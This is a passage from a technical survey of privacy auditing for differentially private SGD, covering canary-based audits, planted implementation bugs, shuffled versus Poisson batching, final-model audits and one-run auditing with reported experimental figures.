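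| Mechanism's own trade-off curve, Bayesian | 7.09 | 7.12 | 6.94 | 7.12 |
| Direct conversion, Clopper–Pearson | 3.63 | 3.85 | 3.25 | 4.09 |
| Direct conversion, Bayesian | 5.07 | 5.15 | 4.65 | 5.09 |

Modi and colleagues count an audit as nearly tight if it comes within about 30% of the proven value, and 5.80 just meets that standard. Most of the improvement came from using the right trade-off curve, but the new design also helped by itself, since direct conversion gave 3.63, compared with less than 1 certified by the 2021 attack.

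In most of their experiments, Nasr and colleagues put the canary into every step, so the scores test only the clipping and the noise. To get these values, they rely on theory to account for the benefit of random batches and the way leakage accumulates over steps. The result is strong evidence that a canary gradient leaks as much per step as the proof assumes, on a real dataset and with a useful model. However, this method can't detect a mistake in how the trainer picks the batches.

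### The dispute over dataset dependence

*A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* concluded in 2022 that "achievable privacy is dataset-dependent". The paper compared datasets by how unevenly the data spread in different directions. A ClipBKD point, which lies along the direction of least variance, influenced the model much more when the spread was uneven. The paper presented this as evidence that real datasets rarely allow the worst case.

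In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that the audited epsilon was similar for photographs, shopping records and random pixels, with Bayesian estimates differing by less than 0.2. They argue that earlier results suggesting otherwise mostly reflected weak attacks. The 2022 audits of DP-SGD had used poisoned images, the outputs of finished models and only 500 training runs.

Findings on whether the dataset matters differ because the audits measured different things. A gradient canary doesn't depend on the data, and it sits in a coordinate where the data contribute almost nothing, so its audited epsilon should hardly vary between datasets. The dataset therefore matters little for the true epsilon of DP-SGD against an attacker who sees every step. An image canary's gradient does depend on the data, as the null result on random data with final-model access suggests, so the dataset matters a great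 deal for attackers limited to images and the finished model.

### Finding errors in code

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), the two main goals of audits are to check that an implementation satisfies its privacy guarantee and to estimate how much a mechanism actually leaks. An unrealistic attacker is a drawback only for estimating leakage, because the guarantee is supposed to hold against every attacker. Any attack that violates the guarantee therefore reveals an error, provided that the auditor and the trainer define neighbouring datasets in the same way.

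The audit also has to be tight to catch small errors. If an audit's lower bound is only a tenth of the true epsilon, it detects an error only when the true epsilon is more than ten times the claimed one. Nasr and colleagues tested this in 2023 by planting three bugs in DP-SGD. The claimed epsilon for each faulty version was 1.27 for one step, the value for σ = 3.

In one version, the trainer clipped the gradients after averaging them. Correct code clips each example's gradient first, so the noise only needs to hide a shift of C divided by the batch size. If the code clips only the average, a single example with a huge gradient can shift it by as much as C. All the auditing methods detected the problem, but direct conversion gave values below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. The Gaussian method gave more than 35.

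Another version added noise that was too weak. This is an easy mistake when several machines share the work, for example if each adds noise to its own average before the results are combined. The Gaussian method detected the bug when the noise was about 17% too weak (a true epsilon of 1.57). The older methods missed it even when the noise was almost 40% too weak (a true epsilon of 2.17).

In the third version, the random number generator had only 100 possible seeds, so the noise could take only 100 different forms. The Gaussian method detected this error, but direct conversion with either kind of interval did not. A similar error, reusing a random seed for different groups of parameters, had appeared in the official DP-SGD example for JAX, a machine-learning library.

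A weak audit is enough to detect a large error. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited backpropagation clipping, a published variant of DP-SGD with a reported accuracy of 98.9% on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.21. They added one mislabelled digit with a small checkerboard in the corner to the training data and looked only at the finished models' loss on it. They had picked this digit from 25 candidates in a preliminary experiment, whose models they discarded so that the selection could not bias the result.

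The auditors trained 100,000 models with the digit and 100,000 without it. The attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and 174 of those trained without it, which certifies an epsilon above 2.79 with a chance of error below one in ten billion. They calculate that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute an epsilon of 0.21 at 99% confidence.

The cause was a misplaced division by the batch size, 4,096. The loss function already averaged over the batch, so each example's signal was 4,096 times smaller when the code clipped it. The code then divided by the batch size again when it set the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too weak. The true worst-case epsilon must have been far above 2.79, so the image audit revealed the error but greatly understated its size. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise.

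The audit did not locate the bug, so Tramèr and colleagues had to read the code to find it. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for locating such bugs. The tool runs the code on one dataset and records the output of every component that adds noise. It then runs the code on a neighbouring dataset and replays the same outputs. Any other difference between the runs shows that data has leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on the data. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy component differ by more than the code declares. Tests on 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, found 13 privacy violations.

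### Shuffled batches reported as Poisson batches

An audit that inserts the canary into every step can't check how the trainer draws batches, and many trainers don't draw them as the usual privacy proof requires. That proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example joins each batch independently. Batch sizes then vary, and an example may appear several times in one pass through the data (an epoch) or not at all. Most software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal batches, so each example appears exactly once per epoch. Shuffling is faster because it avoids random access to a large dataset and suits hardware built for fixed batch sizes. No one had a tight privacy proof for shuffling, so researchers often trained with shuffled batches and reported the epsilon for Poisson sampling.

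Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2026), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited this practice. Their attacker sees one score per batch, as in the 2023 audit, but doesn't know which batch holds the target. If there are T batches in an epoch and only the target's gradient is a canary, the best test is a likelihood ratio that averages over all the places where the target could be:

Λ = (1/T) · Σ_t exp((x_t − ½)/σ²),

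where x_t is the score of batch t. Even when one batch stands out clearly, the factor 1/T weakens the evidence, because a high score is more likely to arise by chance somewhere among T batches. With 100 batches, the evidence is 100 times weaker.

A stronger attacker can remove the factor 1/T by controlling one more example per batch. They insert a gradient exactly opposite to the canary into every batch without the target. These batches then score about −1, while the target's batch scores about +1 if the target is present and about 0 if its gradient has been set to zero. The target's batch stands out in both cases, and the attacker only has to judge by how much. The factor 1/T then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio and cancels.

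The authors first tested a simplified mechanism that adds up fixed numbers with noise and involves no network. With 100 batches and σ = 1, Poisson accounting gives an epsilon of 0.73, and the audit gave 4.01 from a billion observations. They then ran the simplified mechanism with 101 combinations of settings that earlier papers had used to train private models. The audited value clearly exceeded the reported epsilon in about two-thirds of them. The largest gaps in three of the applications were:

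| Application | Reported epsilon (Poisson) | Audited epsilon (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365, photographs of scenes | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| MNLI, sentence pairs | 3.00 | 12.73 |

These figures describe what the published noise levels and batch sizes would allow in the worst case, not the results of attacks on the published models. The gap for CIFAR-10 is very small.

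Annamalai and colleagues also audited small networks for one epoch. On two classes of Fashion-MNIST, with batches of 100 and a Poisson epsilon of 1, the attacker with the opposite gradients reached an epsilon of 3.46 from a million observations. Setting all other gradients to zero raised this only to about 4. With batches of 1,000, the gaps between the audited epsilon and the Poisson epsilon were small or absent, which they attribute partly to interference from the many other images.

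When the target's gradient was the only canary, the audited epsilon stayed below the Poisson value in every setting, so the audit did not detect the violation. The claim that a gradient canary makes the rest of the dataset irrelevant therefore depends on Poisson sampling. With shuffled batches, the other examples affect the worst case even if the attacker sees every step.

Some programs don't shuffle properly. On Purchase-100 at a Poisson epsilon of 0.1, the audit measured an epsilon of 0.09 with a full shuffle, 0.29 when the program shuffled the 10,000 records only within blocks of 1,000, and 1.00 when it formed the batches first and then shuffled their order. A search of public code found about 290 files that batch before shuffling, compared with about 10,800 that shuffle first. Most of this code trains models without differential privacy, so the order doesn't affect any privacy guarantee.

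*Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the trade-off curve for a related scheme that assigns examples to batches at random. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that shuffled and Poisson training have the same worst-case lower bound on leakage, up to a constant factor. Because this is only a lower bound, it does not justify reporting the Poisson epsilon for a shuffled run. Annamalai and colleagues advise trainers to avoid shuffling until someone proves tighter guarantees. They also point to newer sampling schemes that could combine the efficiency of shuffling with provably tight guarantees.

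## Audits that see only the final model

Audits of DP-SGD on real images have come close to the proven epsilon when the auditor saw every training step. The gap is much wider when the auditor sees only the final model, which is all that most trainers publish. In 2023, the best final-model audit by Nasr and colleagues measured an epsilon of 1.6, compared with a proven value of 8. Either their attack was too weak, or keeping the intermediate models secret adds privacy that the proof does not account for.

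When every example takes part in every step, the worst case against an attacker who sees every step is μ = √T/σ, and the best test adds up the T noisy readings of the canary's gradient. If no example's gradient depends on the current model, the final model is the starting point minus the learning rate times the sum of all the noisy gradients, so an attacker who knows the other examples can recover the same total from it. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *The Last Iterate Advantage* to show that, without random batches, the worst case is the same whether the attacker sees every step or only the final model.

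A proof that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy therefore has to restrict the loss function or exploit random batches. Researchers have such proofs for some convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Under further assumptions, the proven epsilon for the final model levels off as training continues, while the usual bound keeps growing. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for these, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, the analysis assumes that the intermediate models are published because nobody knows how to prove the guarantee otherwise.

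### Choosing the starting parameters

The proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting parameters, including ones chosen by an attacker. An audit that starts from random parameters is therefore testing an average case in one respect, even if its canary is a worst-case point. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, looked for a starting point at which ordinary images have small gradients, so that the canary's gradient stands out. Their procedure was:

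1. Split the training images into a private half and an auxiliary half.
2. Train a small convolutional network on the auxiliary half without privacy. This took 5 epochs for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they trained for 300 epochs on CIFAR-100 and then for 100 epochs on the auxiliary half.
3. Starting from that network, run DP-SGD 100 times on the private half and 100 times on the private half plus a blank image. Every image takes part in every step.
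4. Score each finished model by its loss on the blank image, choose the threshold that gives the highest result, and convert the error rates with the Gaussian formulas.
5. Repeat the audit five times and average the results.

For comparison, they ran the same audit from a random starting point shared by all the models. Jagielski and colleagues had already shown that sharing a starting point strengthens an audit, so the difference comes from which starting point the models share.

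| Proven epsilon | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pre-trained start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

At a proven epsilon of 10, pre-training nearly doubled the audited value on MNIST and raised it about sevenfold on CIFAR-10. The canary was the same blank image throughout. (On CIFAR-10 the pre-trained runs also used half the learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.)

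The noise makes each training run slightly different, so the other images' gradients also vary between runs, and an attacker who sees only the final model cannot subtract them. These gradients interfere less with the canary when they are shorter. Annamalai and De Cristofaro tested this explanation by varying the amount of pre-training on MNIST. As pre-training increased from 0 to 5 epochs, the average length of the clipped gradients in the first private step fell from 1.00 to 0.51, with a clipping norm of C = 1, and the audited epsilon rose from 3.41 to 6.48.

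Sample size explains much of the remaining gap on MNIST. At a proven epsilon of 10, the best possible attack makes about 16 errors per 100 models on each side. The Clopper–Pearson bound for 16 in 100 is 24.7%, which the Gaussian formulas convert to an epsilon of about 6.3. The same calculation gives about 1.6 at a proven epsilon of 4 and no positive lower bound at 1. The MNIST results are roughly what the best possible attack would get from 200 models. Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the threshold on the same models, which would raise that attack's result somewhat above this calculation, so a modest gap may remain. On CIFAR-10, the audited value of 4.96 is clearly below 6.3.

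### Other settings that can be average-case

The audit's estimate of epsilon also falls as the private dataset grows. At a proven epsilon of 10, starting from a pre-trained model, the estimates were 7.41 on MNIST and 7.01 on CIFAR-10 with 100 private images, and 7.21 and 6.95 with 1,000. With the full private halves, which had 30,000 and 25,000 images, the estimate was less than one point lower on MNIST and about two points lower on CIFAR-10 than with 1,000 images. The noise needed for a given epsilon doesn't depend on the number of images when all of them take part in every step, and the experiment scaled the learning rate to keep each image's influence constant. The larger datasets therefore differ in how many other gradients are added to the canary's.

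A large clipping length C weakened the audits, as it does for any image canary whose gradient is shorter than C. It also made the models less accurate. On MNIST at a proven epsilon of 1, accuracy fell from 97.2% with C = 1 to 85.6% with C = 10.

The starting point mattered much less when DP-SGD trained only the last layer of a network. Annamalai and De Cristofaro took a large Wide ResNet pre-trained on a public dataset, retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10, and audited it with a ClipBKD canary. At a proven epsilon of 10, they report audited values of 9.19 for a random start and 9.33 for a pre-trained one in their results section, but 7.69 and 8.30 in their introduction. Both pairs are far above what they found for a fully trained network with a random start. A likely reason is that the earlier layers are frozen, so the canary's features stay fixed and its gradient keeps pointing in much the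 same direction.

These last-layer audits also show that choosing the threshold on the same models can push the estimated epsilon above the proven one. At proven epsilons of 1, 2 and 4, the highest of the five runs gave 1.37, 2.10 and 4.28. So at least 3 of the 20 runs across all four privacy levels exceeded the proven value, while valid 95% bounds should do so about once in 20 at most. Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute the excess to random variation between runs, not to a privacy violation.

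The pre-trained start is realistic because trainers often fine-tune a public model on private data, and whoever published that model chose the starting parameters. The experiments also started from an ordinary network that already did the task fairly well. An audit from random parameters can therefore understate the leakage of a fine-tuned model, even with the same canary and the same proven epsilon.

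The main feature of ordinary training that these audits left out was random batches. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used full batches because random ones make tight auditing harder, and they leave open whether a final-model audit can be tight with random batches and a realistic loss. Full batches also slowed training. Their CIFAR-10 networks reached 53.6% accuracy from a random start at a proven epsilon of 10, and about 67% with five times as many steps.

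### Gradients fixed before training

An attacker who sees only the final model may still be allowed to choose gradients. Pradhan and colleagues call this the hidden-state setting and reserve "black-box" for attackers who can only add examples before training and query the finished model. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) studies an attacker who chooses the canary's gradient for every step before training begins. The attacker knows the data, the starting parameters and the batches, but cannot adjust the gradients in response to intermediate models.

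In one such audit, the canary's gradient has its full norm C in a single coordinate, always with the same sign. After training, the attacker measures how far that parameter has moved from its starting value. If the canary takes part in T steps, its contributions add up to T·C, while the noise has standard deviation σC√T. The signal-to-noise ratio is √T/σ, which is also the most that an attacker with access to every step could get.

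As in the 2023 audits with access to every step, this works if the other images barely affect the chosen parameter. Cebere and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 62,006 parameters on CIFAR-10, using batches of 128. The other images add a variance of only about 0.002·C² per step to a typical parameter, while the noise at σ = 4 adds 16·C². Any parameter can therefore be used, and the audit was tight for both this network and a larger residual network when the canary took part in all 250 steps.

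In a network with 68 parameters, trained on housing records in batches of 400, the same estimate is about 5.9·C². A randomly chosen parameter no longer gave a tight audit, but Cebere and colleagues got a nearly tight one by simulating training in advance and choosing the parameter that moved least.

The usual attack with a mislabelled image was far from tight in these experiments, partly because an image's gradient doesn't stay at length C throughout training. Cebere and colleagues add that the loss on the image only indirectly measures whether its gradients went into the model.

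Each audit used 5,000 models and chose the threshold on those same models. The stated justification is that differential privacy holds against every classifier. That is true, but the chosen threshold could still perform well on these models partly by chance, though the effect should be small with so many models. The Gaussian formulas are also better justified here than in most final-model audits, because a constant shift in a sum of Gaussian noise gives an exactly Gaussian trade-off curve.

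### How often the canary takes part

The audit became looser when the canary was inserted at only some of the steps. Cebere and colleagues inserted it at every step, every 5th step or every 25th step, and lengthened training so that it was always inserted 250 times. The proven epsilon stayed the same, because the proof does not lower epsilon for steps without the canary, but the audited epsilon fell as insertions became rarer.

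The formula for the fixed gradient shows why. If the canary joins m steps out of m·k, its contributions still add up to m·C, but the noise from all the steps accumulates to σC√(m·k). The attacker is left with

μ = √m / (σ√k).

With m = 100 steps and a noise multiplier of σ = 10, a canary included in every step gives μ = 1 and epsilon = 4.38. Including it in every 5th step gives μ = 0.45 and an epsilon of about 1.8, and including it in every 25th step gives μ = 0.2 and an epsilon of about 0.7.

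The proof cannot simply subtract this extra noise, because a canary could change the model so that the other examples' gradients differ at later steps, and these changes could preserve the canary's effect. An attacker with a fixed gradient in one coordinate cannot cause this.

Cebere and colleagues therefore also gave the attacker control of the loss function, in a model with a single parameter. The canary takes part only in the first step and moves the parameter by C. In each later step, the other examples push the parameter by the largest amount clipping allows, in one direction if it is above C/2 and in the other if it is below, so the outcome of the first step influences all the later ones.

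When batches were large relative to the noise, this attack stayed tight, and after 25 steps the final parameter leaked as much about the canary as the first step had. When batches were small, the other examples' gradients were too weak to overcome the noise, and the audited epsilon fell before settling at a positive constant. If those gradients had not responded to the canary at all, the audited epsilon would have fallen towards zero in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

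Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, reached the large-batch conclusion independently, with random batches and a canary that can take part at any step. With x_t for the noisy reading at step t in units of C, the best test with every-step access adds up

ln(1 − q + q·exp((2x_t − 1) / (2σ²)))

over all the steps. Annamalai constructed a non-convex loss whose gradients perform this calculation during training and store the running total in the model. The final model then leaks as much as the whole sequence, and audits of it matched the proven epsilon. Cebere and colleagues point out that this construction implicitly assumes a large batch relative to the noise.

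These results rule out a general theorem that hiding intermediate models makes DP-SGD more private for every non-convex loss. If an example takes part in every step, hiding the intermediate models does not improve privacy in the worst case. Hiding them may still help when examples take part rarely and batches are small, but it won't completely remove the trace of an old example. Cebere and colleagues therefore conclude that methods that try to "unlearn" a person's data by continuing to train with noise cannot guarantee complete deletion for non-convex models.

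The results are less informative about ordinary classifiers, because no one has shown that a real photograph and a real network can behave like the one-parameter construction. Cebere and colleagues doubt that a single image could influence the other gradients so strongly, and they consider the fixed-gradient canary more realistic. Feng and Tramèr have shown that maliciously designed architecture and initial weights can make a chosen input produce gradients almost entirely in one coordinate throughout training.

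### An exact epsilon for linear losses

Steinke and colleagues approached the problem by making an assumption that allows an exact answer. Suppose that every example's loss is a linear function of the parameters, so that its gradient never changes. The finished model is then the starting point minus a sum of fixed gradients and noise. Only the canary's direction matters, and the canary contributes once for each batch that includes it. In units of C, the attacker has to tell apart

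P = Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) and Q = N(0, σ²T),

where P applies if the canary was in the training set. The epsilon for this pair can be computed numerically in advance, without training any models. It is exact for linear losses and is never higher than the standard proven epsilon.

"The Last Iterate Advantage" assumes linear losses because existing attacks do best when the canary's gradient is constant and unrelated to the other gradients. Real networks don't have linear losses, so the paper presents its result as a heuristic for them.

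The difference from the standard analysis is small when each step is very noisy. In the earlier run with 2,500 steps, q = 0.082 and σ = 3, the canary joins about 205 batches, and the accumulated noise has standard deviation 3·√2,500 = 150. The gap is 1.37 standard deviations, which gives an epsilon of about 6.3, compared with μ = 1.40 and an epsilon of 6.5 from the approximate formula for every-step access.

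The two analyses differ more when there is less noise. Ignoring the randomness in how often the canary joins, the linear analysis gives μ ≈ q√T/σ, while the approximation for every-step access gives q·√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). The second value is 3% higher at σ = 3, 31% higher at σ = 1 and 81% higher at σ = 0.7. An attacker who sees every step can sometimes identify individual steps that included the canary, which an attacker who sees only the total cannot do.

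Steinke and colleagues compared the heuristic with audits of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using 512 models with the canary and 512 without it:

| Batch size | Test accuracy | Standard proven epsilon | Linear-loss epsilon | Audited epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 79.5% | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| 512 | 79.9% | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 78.2% | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |

They take this as a challenge to the usual advice to train with large batches, because the standard epsilon rises steeply for small batches while the other two measures hardly change. This evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The linear-loss epsilon is stable by design, because they set the noise to keep it roughly constant. An audit that finds 1.7 when the true value could be 6 or more may also miss a real difference between the batch sizes.

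Steinke and colleagues also tried a gradient canary confined to one coordinate. Gradient canaries are the strongest choice when the auditor sees every step, but this one did worse than image canaries when the other training data were real images. Cebere and colleagues reported tight audits in a different set-up. At the batch size of 4,096 used here, a canary joins only about one step in twelve, and Cebere and colleagues also found looser audits when canaries were inserted infrequently. When Steinke and colleagues replaced the other gradients with zeros and ran the audit 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without it, the audited epsilon came close to the linear-loss value except in very short runs. The other images therefore account for much of the gap between the two values, at least for this attack.

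All their audits of realistic training gave estimates below the linear-loss epsilon. That makes the linear-loss epsilon a useful forecast of what current attacks will find, and a target for better attacks. It can't replace a proof, because attacks on real networks may improve. The audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro don't test it, because they use full batches, for which the linear-loss epsilon equals the standard one.

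### Where the linear analysis fails

Steinke and colleagues constructed several cases in which the final model leaks more than their linear formula predicts. The simplest uses a regulariser, a term added to the loss to keep the parameters small. DP-SGD doesn't clip the regulariser's gradient because it doesn't depend on the private data. A strong enough regulariser resets the model to zero before each update, so the final model contains only the last step. The formula sometimes gives a lower epsilon for T steps than for one, because extra steps add noise as well as signal, and in those settings the reset model leaks more than predicted. Taking the highest epsilon the formula gives for any run length up to T fixes this case.

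Even the repaired formula slightly underestimates epsilon when a weaker regulariser halves the parameters at each step. With 3 steps, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 2.222 and the true epsilon is at least 2.274. The excess was at most about 3% across the settings tested.

Much larger violations are possible if the model can store a record of earlier training steps. In one construction, an artificial regulariser shifts each parameter's value to the next parameter at every step and multiplies it by a large constant. The canary's gradient directly affects only the first parameter. The shifts keep each step's noisy result in a separate parameter, and the multiplication makes later noise negligible by comparison. An attacker can therefore read a noisy record of every step from the final model, so the standard proven epsilon is nearly exact.

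The last counterexample needs no regulariser and relies on malicious training data. The model has one parameter for each step, and at step i the canary adds 1 to parameter i. The other examples have gradients designed to do three jobs:

- They cancel the noise in parameters that the canary has yet to use.
- They check whether the parameter from the previous step is above a threshold, and replace it with a large positive or negative number depending on the answer.
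- They keep rewriting the older answers so that later noise can't blur them.

This attack matched the standard proven epsilon over 100,000 runs, even though the attacker saw only the final model. It needs batches large enough that clipping doesn't limit the rewriting, which is close to the condition Cebere and colleagues found. Steinke and colleagues consider such cases highly artificial, but the cases show why any proof of a lower epsilon for the final model must exclude some losses or datasets that the standard proof allows.

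### Final-model audits in 2025 and 2026

More recent audits of image classifiers have mostly still found a gap between measured and proven epsilon. Modi and colleagues (2026) used random batches and the same random starting point for every run in an experiment. Their measured values for a blank canary at a proven epsilon of 10 include 3.71 on MNIST and 0.46 on CIFAR-10, close to the 3.41 and 0.69 that Annamalai and De Cristofaro found from a random start with full batches. This agreement makes it less likely that either team's low CIFAR-10 value is due to its particular training set-up.

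Modi and colleagues also repeated the blank-image audit at lower proven epsilons. The table shows their results with the Gaussian formulas when they set aside 75% of the models to choose the threshold:

| Proven epsilon | MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
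| 10 | 2.71 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

Setting aside 75% of 400 models leaves only about 50 trained with the audited point and 50 trained without it for the estimate. With so few models, even a perfect attack would typically certify an epsilon of only about 4.9 when the proven epsilon is 10, so part of the gap between audited and proven epsilon on MNIST comes from the small sample. The small CIFAR-10 network's audited epsilon falls from 0.93 to 0 as the privacy guarantee weakens, which is almost certainly due to chance.

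They also tested averaging the gradients of four altered copies of each image before clipping. With this change, the small CIFAR-10 network reached 70.5% accuracy at a proven epsilon of 10. The audited epsilon was zero in every calculation that used a valid or partly valid threshold, and in direct conversion without separate models. The same network without averaging also gave zero in most of these calculations, so it is unclear whether averaging makes the canary harder to detect or 400 models were too few to detect it.

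Boglioni and colleagues (2025) audited small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, at a proven epsilon of 8. Their reported lower bounds on epsilon include 0.088 for random canaries and 0.392 for canaries selected by the Gradient Max method. A second calculation gave 0.093 and 0.502. These low values come from audits that test many canaries in one training run, which saves much computation but changes how much an audit can certify.

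## Many canaries in a single training run

Most of the audits described so far trained hundreds or thousands of models to test one canary, which takes too much compute for a large network. In a one-run audit, the auditor puts hundreds or thousands of canaries into a single training run and guesses which of them the trainer used. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Detectability without Interference*, using a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy. Training 1,288 models to test one optimised image took 167.5 GPU-hours. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack detected the image in 72% of the models that had trained on it. Testing 1,000 optimised images in one model took 0.13 GPU-hours, and the attack detected 31% of those the model had trained on.

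An auditor with thousands of models can test a single worst-case point in all of them. A one-run audit needs many canaries to collect enough guesses, so its result depends on how easily a typical canary can be detected. The canaries also interfere with one another because they all affect the same network.

### One coin flip per canary

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proposed the following procedure:

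1. The auditor prepares m canaries and flips a fair coin for each one. The canary joins the training set on heads and stays out on tails.
2. The trainer runs DP-SGD once on the selected canaries and on ordinary images that are always present.
3. The auditor gives every canary a score, whether or not it took part. With final-model access, the score is how much the loss on the canary fell between the starting model and the finished one. With every-step access, the auditor takes the dot product of each parameter update with the canary's clipped gradient and adds up the results.
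4. The auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and converts the count into a lower bound on epsilon.

Inserting k copies of one canary forces the auditor to divide the result by roughly k. Separate coin flips avoid this. Suppose that δ = 0 and that an attacker sees the model and knows the coin flips of all the other canaries. The model is at most e^ε times as likely with the remaining canary as without it. Since the coin was fair, the attacker's guess is right with probability at most

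p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

This limit holds whatever the outcomes of the other guesses, so the number of correct guesses out of r can't tend to be higher than the number of heads in r flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The proof doesn't require the scores to be independent. Earlier auditors also pooled guesses about many canaries in one model, but they had to assume independence.

### From correct guesses to epsilon

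Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are right. Setting p = 0.9 gives ε = ln(90/10) = 2.20. To allow for luck, the auditor takes the largest ε at which the probability of 90 or more correct guesses is at most 5%, which is 1.63. With 900 correct guesses out of 1,000, this value rises to 2.02.

The bound can come close to the true epsilon. Steinke and colleagues calculated that an auditor who is right in 98.2% of 10,000 guesses, the highest rate that an epsilon of 4 permits, certifies a lower bound of 3.87.

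The bound is much looser for Gaussian noise. In another calculation, each of 100,000 canaries produces a score with standard deviation 2 and a mean of +1 if the canary was in the training data and −1 if it was not. The true epsilon is 4.38. An auditor who guessed for every canary would be right 69% of the time, which gives a lower bound on epsilon of only about 0.8. Guessing only on the most extreme scores raises the bound to as much as 2.675, reached with 1,510 guesses, of which 1,439 are right.

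The allowance for failure, δ, explains part of the remaining gap. Without it, 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 would certify an ε of about 2.8. The theorem must hold for every algorithm with the claimed (ε, δ), including one whose rare failures all happen together. With 100,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, such an algorithm could allow about 40 extra correct guesses in one run out of twenty. DP-SGD is unlikely to behave like this, but Steinke and colleagues found no general way to rule it out.

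### Results on CIFAR-10

For their main audit, Steinke and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 gradient canaries, each confined to its own coordinate. They had access to every training step. At proven epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audited values were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At a proven epsilon of 8, the canaries lowered test accuracy from 78% to 76%. They tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which slightly overstates the confidence. The full version of their paper includes a variant of the theorem that accounts for this choice.

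The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues certified a lower bound of 5.80 on epsilon, against a proven upper bound of 8, but it relied on theory to account for the effect of random batches. In a one-run audit, the trainer's own code selects batches from data that includes the canaries, so the audit also tests that code.

Adding more ordinary images considerably weakened the final-model audits but not the audits with gradient canaries. In the final-model audits, Steinke and colleagues used test images with correct or random wrong labels as canaries, and the result also depended on how many they used. They suggest that too few canaries leave a wide confidence interval, while a network can't memorise them all if there are too many.

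Later teams ran the same procedure on full-size training sets. Boglioni and colleagues used 1,000 canaries and 49,000 other images from CIFAR-10. At a proven epsilon of 8, the audit's average lower bound on epsilon was 0.285 with random images as canaries and 0.308 with mislabelled ones. Both are less than a tenth of the 3.5 that an auditor with access to every training step got from gradient canaries.

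### What guessing can reveal at best

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, asked how much such an audit could find with the best possible canaries and guesses. They show three ways in which it can fail, each with an algorithm that has no finite epsilon:

- **Few exposed records.** An algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor can be sure about that record but has to guess blindly about the others.
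- **Rare bad outcomes.** An algorithm publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, the auditor is right 50.5% of the time on average.
- **Interference.** Each record is a 0 or a 1, and an algorithm publishes only whether the total is odd or even. Someone who knew all the other records could work out the last one, but the auditor knows none of them and can do no better than chance.

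They prove that these three effects account for the whole gap between the best guessing accuracy and the accuracy that epsilon permits. When the auditor abstains on some canaries, only the ones it guesses about affect the result, which reduces the problem of few exposed records but doesn't remove it. At 95% confidence, an auditor whose guesses are all correct can certify no lower bound on epsilon above zero from four guesses, 0.2 from five, 1.05 from ten and 3.5 from a hundred. The audit would therefore miss a single completely exposed image among 1,000 canaries, although a multi-run audit of that image would find it.

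DP-SGD sums gradients, so the main concern is that canaries interfere with each other. Suppose the trainer takes one full-batch step with σ = 2, which gives μ = 0.5 and an epsilon of 2. If eight canaries share a coordinate, an auditor testing one of them doesn't know which of the other seven took part. Each of the seven adds a variance of C²/4 to the reading, so μ for the tested canary falls from 0.50 to 0.42.

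Sharing coordinates can still help, because more canaries give the auditor more extreme scores to guess from. Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates, 100 steps and a proven epsilon of 2. An auditor who made 100 guesses certified an average lower bound on epsilon of 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight. Adding many more canaries lowered the bound again. The simulation used synthetic gradients and no images, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't predict the result for a real classifier.

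They also propose an adaptive audit in which the auditor learns after each guess whether the canary was included and can subtract its contribution before the next guess. In a one-step simulation, the ordinary audit got worse with more than five canaries per coordinate, while the adaptive one kept improving. They leave adaptive attacks on real networks for future work.

### Using the whole curve or the raw scores

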